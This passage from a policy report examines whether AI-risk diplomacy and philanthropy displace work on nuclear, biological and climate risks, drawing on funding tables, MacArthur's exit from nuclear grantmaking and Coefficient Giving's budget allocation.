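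### Whether separate ministries solve the problem

Defenders of AI diplomacy can reply that it need not use arms control staff. The US Treasury leads the talks with China, and G7 governments have given most of their AI work to industry and technology ministers. Those ministers met in Montréal in December 2025 and agreed on a declaration about AI, quantum technology and supply chains (G7 (2025)). When their predecessors met in Italy in March 2024, 31 of their 44 commitments were about AI. Moving officials to AI from broadband or small-business support does not reduce the staff working on nuclear diplomacy.

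The argument that AI doesn't compete with other risks for diplomats' time because separate ministries handle them is convincing for large governments and for talks about economic uses of AI. It is weaker for military AI, because diplomats who negotiate on other weapons also negotiate on AI in nuclear command. At the UN, the same committee voted on human control of nuclear command and on the usual disarmament resolutions. Separate ministries also don't help a three-person mission, where one diplomat still has to represent all the ministries at home.

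AI can also take up time in meetings that governments set up for something else. When G7 energy and environment ministers met in Toronto in October 2025, they agreed on a work plan for energy and AI. It contained 21 commitments, the second most of the nine documents they produced. G7 leaders had asked for the plan at their Kananaskis summit, so part of a meeting that might have dealt with emissions went to AI. Some of that work could help the climate if it makes data centres more efficient. But it took the time of officials who handle climate, even though technology ministers were in charge of AI.

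## Funding for AI risk and for other catastrophic risks

Donors and governments have spent much more on AI risk since 2023. If that money came out of programmes on nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate, the shift could weaken those fields even if diplomats had time for all of them. Most private grants for AI safety pay for research and training, but some support diplomacy. The Astralis Foundation, for example, funds international cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

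### What donors give to each risk

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main AI safety funders. The entries on its list add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for more than half of each total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also reports its grants on biological risk.

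Nuclear risk receives far less funding. In *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, Benjamin Todd estimated it at about $30 million a year. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites $27.2 million for 2021 from the Peace and Security Funding Map database. Climate receives the most by a wide margin, according to an estimate by the ClimateWorks Foundation.

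| Risk | Amount | Year | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About $570 million | 2025 | Manifund | Listed AI safety funders, with some double counting |
| AI | About $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Manifund | The same list, including new funders |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | One funder |
| Biosecurity | Over $150 million | 2026, to September | Coefficient Giving | One funder |
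| Nuclear | $27.2 million | 2021 | Peace and Security Funding Map | Recorded grants on nuclear issues |
| Nuclear | About $30 million | About 2023 | Todd | Rough estimate for the whole field |
| Climate | $9.3–15.8 billion | 2023 | ClimateWorks Foundation | Foundations and individuals; cutting emissions only |

Donors gave roughly 19 times as much to AI risk in 2025 as Todd's estimate for nuclear risk, but only about 4–6% of the climate total. These comparisons are rough because funding estimates differ. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $409 million, which includes a general fund for catastrophic risks, while Coefficient counts $351 million in AI grants. Nuclear totals vary even more, with one count for 2018 at $51.9 million and another at $83.7 million.

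A funding gap between two fields doesn't show that money moved from one to the other. Evidence of displacement would be convincing if a single donor funded both fields from one budget, funding for the older field fell as funding for AI rose, and the donor said it had chosen between them.

### Why MacArthur left the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had supported nuclear work since the 1980s. When it left, it was providing about half of the field's philanthropic money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, cites estimates of 45% and 54%.

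The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear work, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It had given the field just over $100 million since 2015. The foundation announced its exit in February 2021, made 52 final grants worth about $30 million, and scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023.

In 2015, MacArthur started to concentrate on a few time-limited programmes that it called Big Bets. The nuclear one aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for bombs. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 made this harder. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who all worked on the programme, explain in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation saw no "line of sight" to its goals in the time available.

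That explains why MacArthur ended one strategy, but not why it left the field. A commenter on Todd's post points out that the outside evaluation behind the decision covered only the work on bomb materials, and that the evaluators warned against applying its findings to nuclear grants in general. The commenter blames internal politics and changing priorities. MacArthur had a new president at the time, and its lead nuclear officer had recently left for another foundation.

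AI played no visible part in the decision, which came almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* shows that the foundation launched an AI programme only in 2025. That programme deals with the economy and the workforce, especially young people in Chicago, not with catastrophic risk. MacArthur has also joined nine other foundations in a $500 million, five-year initiative on AI's effects on society. MacArthur therefore meets only the first of the three conditions for displacement, a single donor.

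The timing fits crowding out better in the case of climate, because MacArthur's climate programme ends in 2026, a year after its AI programme began. But the climate programme was another time-limited Big Bet, and the foundation has also closed its time-limited programmes on Nigeria and criminal justice. AI could still make MacArthur less likely to return to nuclear or climate work. The foundation says it won't reinstate old strategies but may fund new work on related problems, and that work would now have to compete with AI for funding.

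Nuclear funding was also shrinking before MacArthur decided to leave. The total in the Peace and Security Funding Map fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020. Yearly totals can drop sharply when a few large grants end, so these figures may exaggerate the decline. Still, most of the growth in AI giving came several years after it.

### Why other donors didn't replace MacArthur

In 2022 the loss of MacArthur's funding looked manageable. Toma (2022) estimated the remaining gap at about $5 million a year after counting new funders. These included Longview, which considered entering the field because MacArthur was leaving, and the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which planned to give about $10 million a year.

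FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund. Longview had already hired two nuclear specialists, but according to Todd they had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023. He adds that Open Philanthropy didn't make up the shortfall because it had raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy's choice is the strongest evidence of displacement among private donors. The organisation, which had largely one source of money, preferred AI and biosecurity to nuclear risk when the nuclear field badly needed help. But it declined to expand into that field and did not cut an existing programme to pay for AI. The account of its reasons also comes from Todd rather than from Open Philanthropy. Todd wasn't sure that nuclear grants would do more good, and did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake.

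Lack of money can't explain the same choice in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety and related work. Replacing the $20 million a year that Todd thought the nuclear field had lost would take less than 6% of that. Coefficient must either expect less benefit from nuclear grants or lack the people to make them. It describes staff time as the main limit on its work on AI and biosecurity, so AI could crowd out other risks by taking up grantmakers' time, even when there is plenty of money.

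Nuclear funding may also be weak because donors doubt it gets results. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* argues that donors are unlikely to invest more in arms control unless they change their expectations about impact or someone addresses their concerns. A donor who thinks no grant will persuade Beijing or Moscow to limit its arsenal would not fund arms control even if there were no AI safety work to fund.

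Some nuclear funding has returned. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes a group of funders that promised up to $10.2 million over two years. Longview and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, were among the first members. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) links the launch to worries about nuclear proliferation in Europe and South Korea. Interest in AI evidently didn't stop these donors from responding to a nuclear danger.

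The consortium is still small. In its first round, it received nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for proposals that members considered promising at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of that amount.

### How donors divide a growing budget

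Coefficient Giving funds several causes and tries to equalise marginal returns across them, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the next dollar would do more good in AI than in biosecurity, Coefficient should move money to AI until the next dollar would do as much good in either.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to divide among several fields. Within a field, each doubling of funding adds the same benefit, and that benefit is larger in more promising fields. The donor should then divide the money in proportion to how promising each field is. If AI has a weight of 2, and biosecurity and nuclear risk have a weight of 1 each, AI gets $50 million and the others get $25 million each. If AI comes to look three times as promising, its weight rises to 6, so it gets $75 million and the others get $12.5 million each.

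| Total budget | Weight of AI | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $100 million | 6 | $75 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $200 million | 6 | $150 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $200 million | 2 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

If the budget doubles to $200 million, the older fields get as much as they did at first. But each would have received $50 million if AI had not become more promising. AI can therefore displace funding for other fields even when their grants rise.

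They do if AI is the reason the budget grew. Berger thinks the AI boom will probably bring a surge of new philanthropy, presumably because shareholders in AI companies will have more to give. Without AI, the donor in the example might still have $100 million, and the older fields would be no better off than they are now.

Coefficient's actual grants look more like this favourable case. Between 2024 and 2025, its AI grants rose from $168 million to $351 million and its biosecurity grants from $30 million to $65 million, so both slightly more than doubled. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced a further $1 billion commitment to health and poverty programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Berger acknowledged that Coefficient still makes "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds, but nearly every fund had a larger budget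 in 2026. There is no sign that AI has displaced biosecurity at Coefficient.

Longview focuses mostly on AI. It directed more than $75 million in 2025, of which Manifund attributes about $60 million to AI safety, and it had set a target of $200 million for 2026 in its hiring materials. But most of this money comes from donors who take Longview's advice and make their own decisions, so a donor interested only in AI does not take money from nuclear work by giving through Longview. Longview started its nuclear programme in 2022 and has kept it while closing a more general fund for emerging risks.

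The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the software investor Jaan Tallinn, concentrates more heavily on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outsider's analysis, classified 86% of the fund's $34 million in grants as AI and 7% as biosecurity. Figures for one year can't show whether AI's share grew at the expense of other causes. In 2026 the fund added a separate climate round of $2–4 million, which is small for climate funding but is new money from donors who mostly support AI safety.

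### Grants that combine AI with older risks

Some grants fund work on AI together with nuclear or biological risk. These grants increase funding for nuclear or biological risk if the money comes from an AI budget, or if concern about AI persuades a donor to enlarge a nuclear or biosecurity budget. If the money comes from an unchanged nuclear budget, they displace other nuclear projects. Researchers may also relabel their usual work as AI work because donors like the subject.

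Nuclear funders have so far paid for AI research from their own budgets. In January 2026, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants, including research on how AI and space are changing nuclear risks. Eight of the grants came from the consortium's call for proposals, so this sum overlaps with the consortium's $5.44 million. Because the consortium rejected almost everyone who applied, any AI project it chose took the place of another nuclear proposal. Choosing the AI project could still be right if AI makes a false warning more likely. Carnegie also funded training for new nuclear specialists and simulations of how to calm a crisis, so AI has not taken over its programme.

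AI may also help attract new donors to work on nuclear risk. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* lists military AI among the foundation's interests, alongside weapons of mass destruction. But the foundation's main stated reason for joining was the danger of nuclear weapons, so it might well have joined even without an interest in AI.

The evidence that AI attracts extra money is stronger in biosecurity. Coefficient's biosecurity team warned in its April 2026 call for proposals that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. By then, the team's budget had grown to several times its 2024 level. Its plan against engineered pandemics relies on protective masks, safer buildings, better detection of unknown pathogens, and faster vaccines and treatments. These would be useful whether or not AI had helped design the pathogen, so the plan is much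 more than relabeled AI research.

AI funders are also moving into biology. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has appointed a head of "bio-resilience" within its programme on AI. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the whole programme, but by November it had not published the recipients. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has listed ten projects it wants to fund someone to start, all in biosecurity. Biosecurity, the older field, would probably not have received this money without concern about AI.

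### Public budgets

Governments spend less on AI safety than the attention it receives might suggest. Britain gave its AI institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the United States set aside $10 million for its own in 2024. Older bodies that deal with other catastrophic risks have budgets ranging from very large to tiny.

| Body or purpose | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | $4.2 billion | 2026–27 |
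| International Atomic Energy Agency, regular budget | Over €400 million | Each year |
| UN disarmament office | Tens of millions of dollars | Each year |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About $1.4 million | Each year, around 2020 |
| Climate finance for developing countries | $115.9 billion | 2022 |

The climate figure is from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and includes private investment that public money attracted. In 2024, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035.

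The WHO's budget is about $1.1 billion below its original proposal for the same two years. The United States' departure from the WHO explains this shortfall much better than funding for AI risk does. The initial funding for the British and American AI safety institutes equals only about an eighth of the shortfall, and the UN's AI panel and Dialogue are also too small to account for it.

Britain offers an unusually clear test of whether AI spending displaces foreign aid, because its government pays for both an AI institute and aid. In February 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that aid would fall from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The money was for defence, not AI, so the cut does not show AI spending displacing aid. Companies and foundations have also paid for some of the institute's work. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among the backers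 of the institute's research fund of more than £27 million.

AI funding is more likely to displace other funding where governments give voluntarily. Much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's money comes from dues set by a formula, and a ministry can't easily redirect those dues to AI. The WHO depends much more on voluntary contributions. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a fund to help developing countries use AI. If governments pay for the fund from shrinking aid budgets, it could compete with health and climate programmes.

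Losing even one donor would hurt the Biological Weapons Convention, but its budget is so small that governments could easily afford to fund both it and work on AI risk. Britain's first £100 million for AI could have paid for the convention for nearly 90 years, at the budget that the philosopher Toby Ord cited in 2020. Governments keep the convention's support unit at about four people because they have never agreed to give it more to do.
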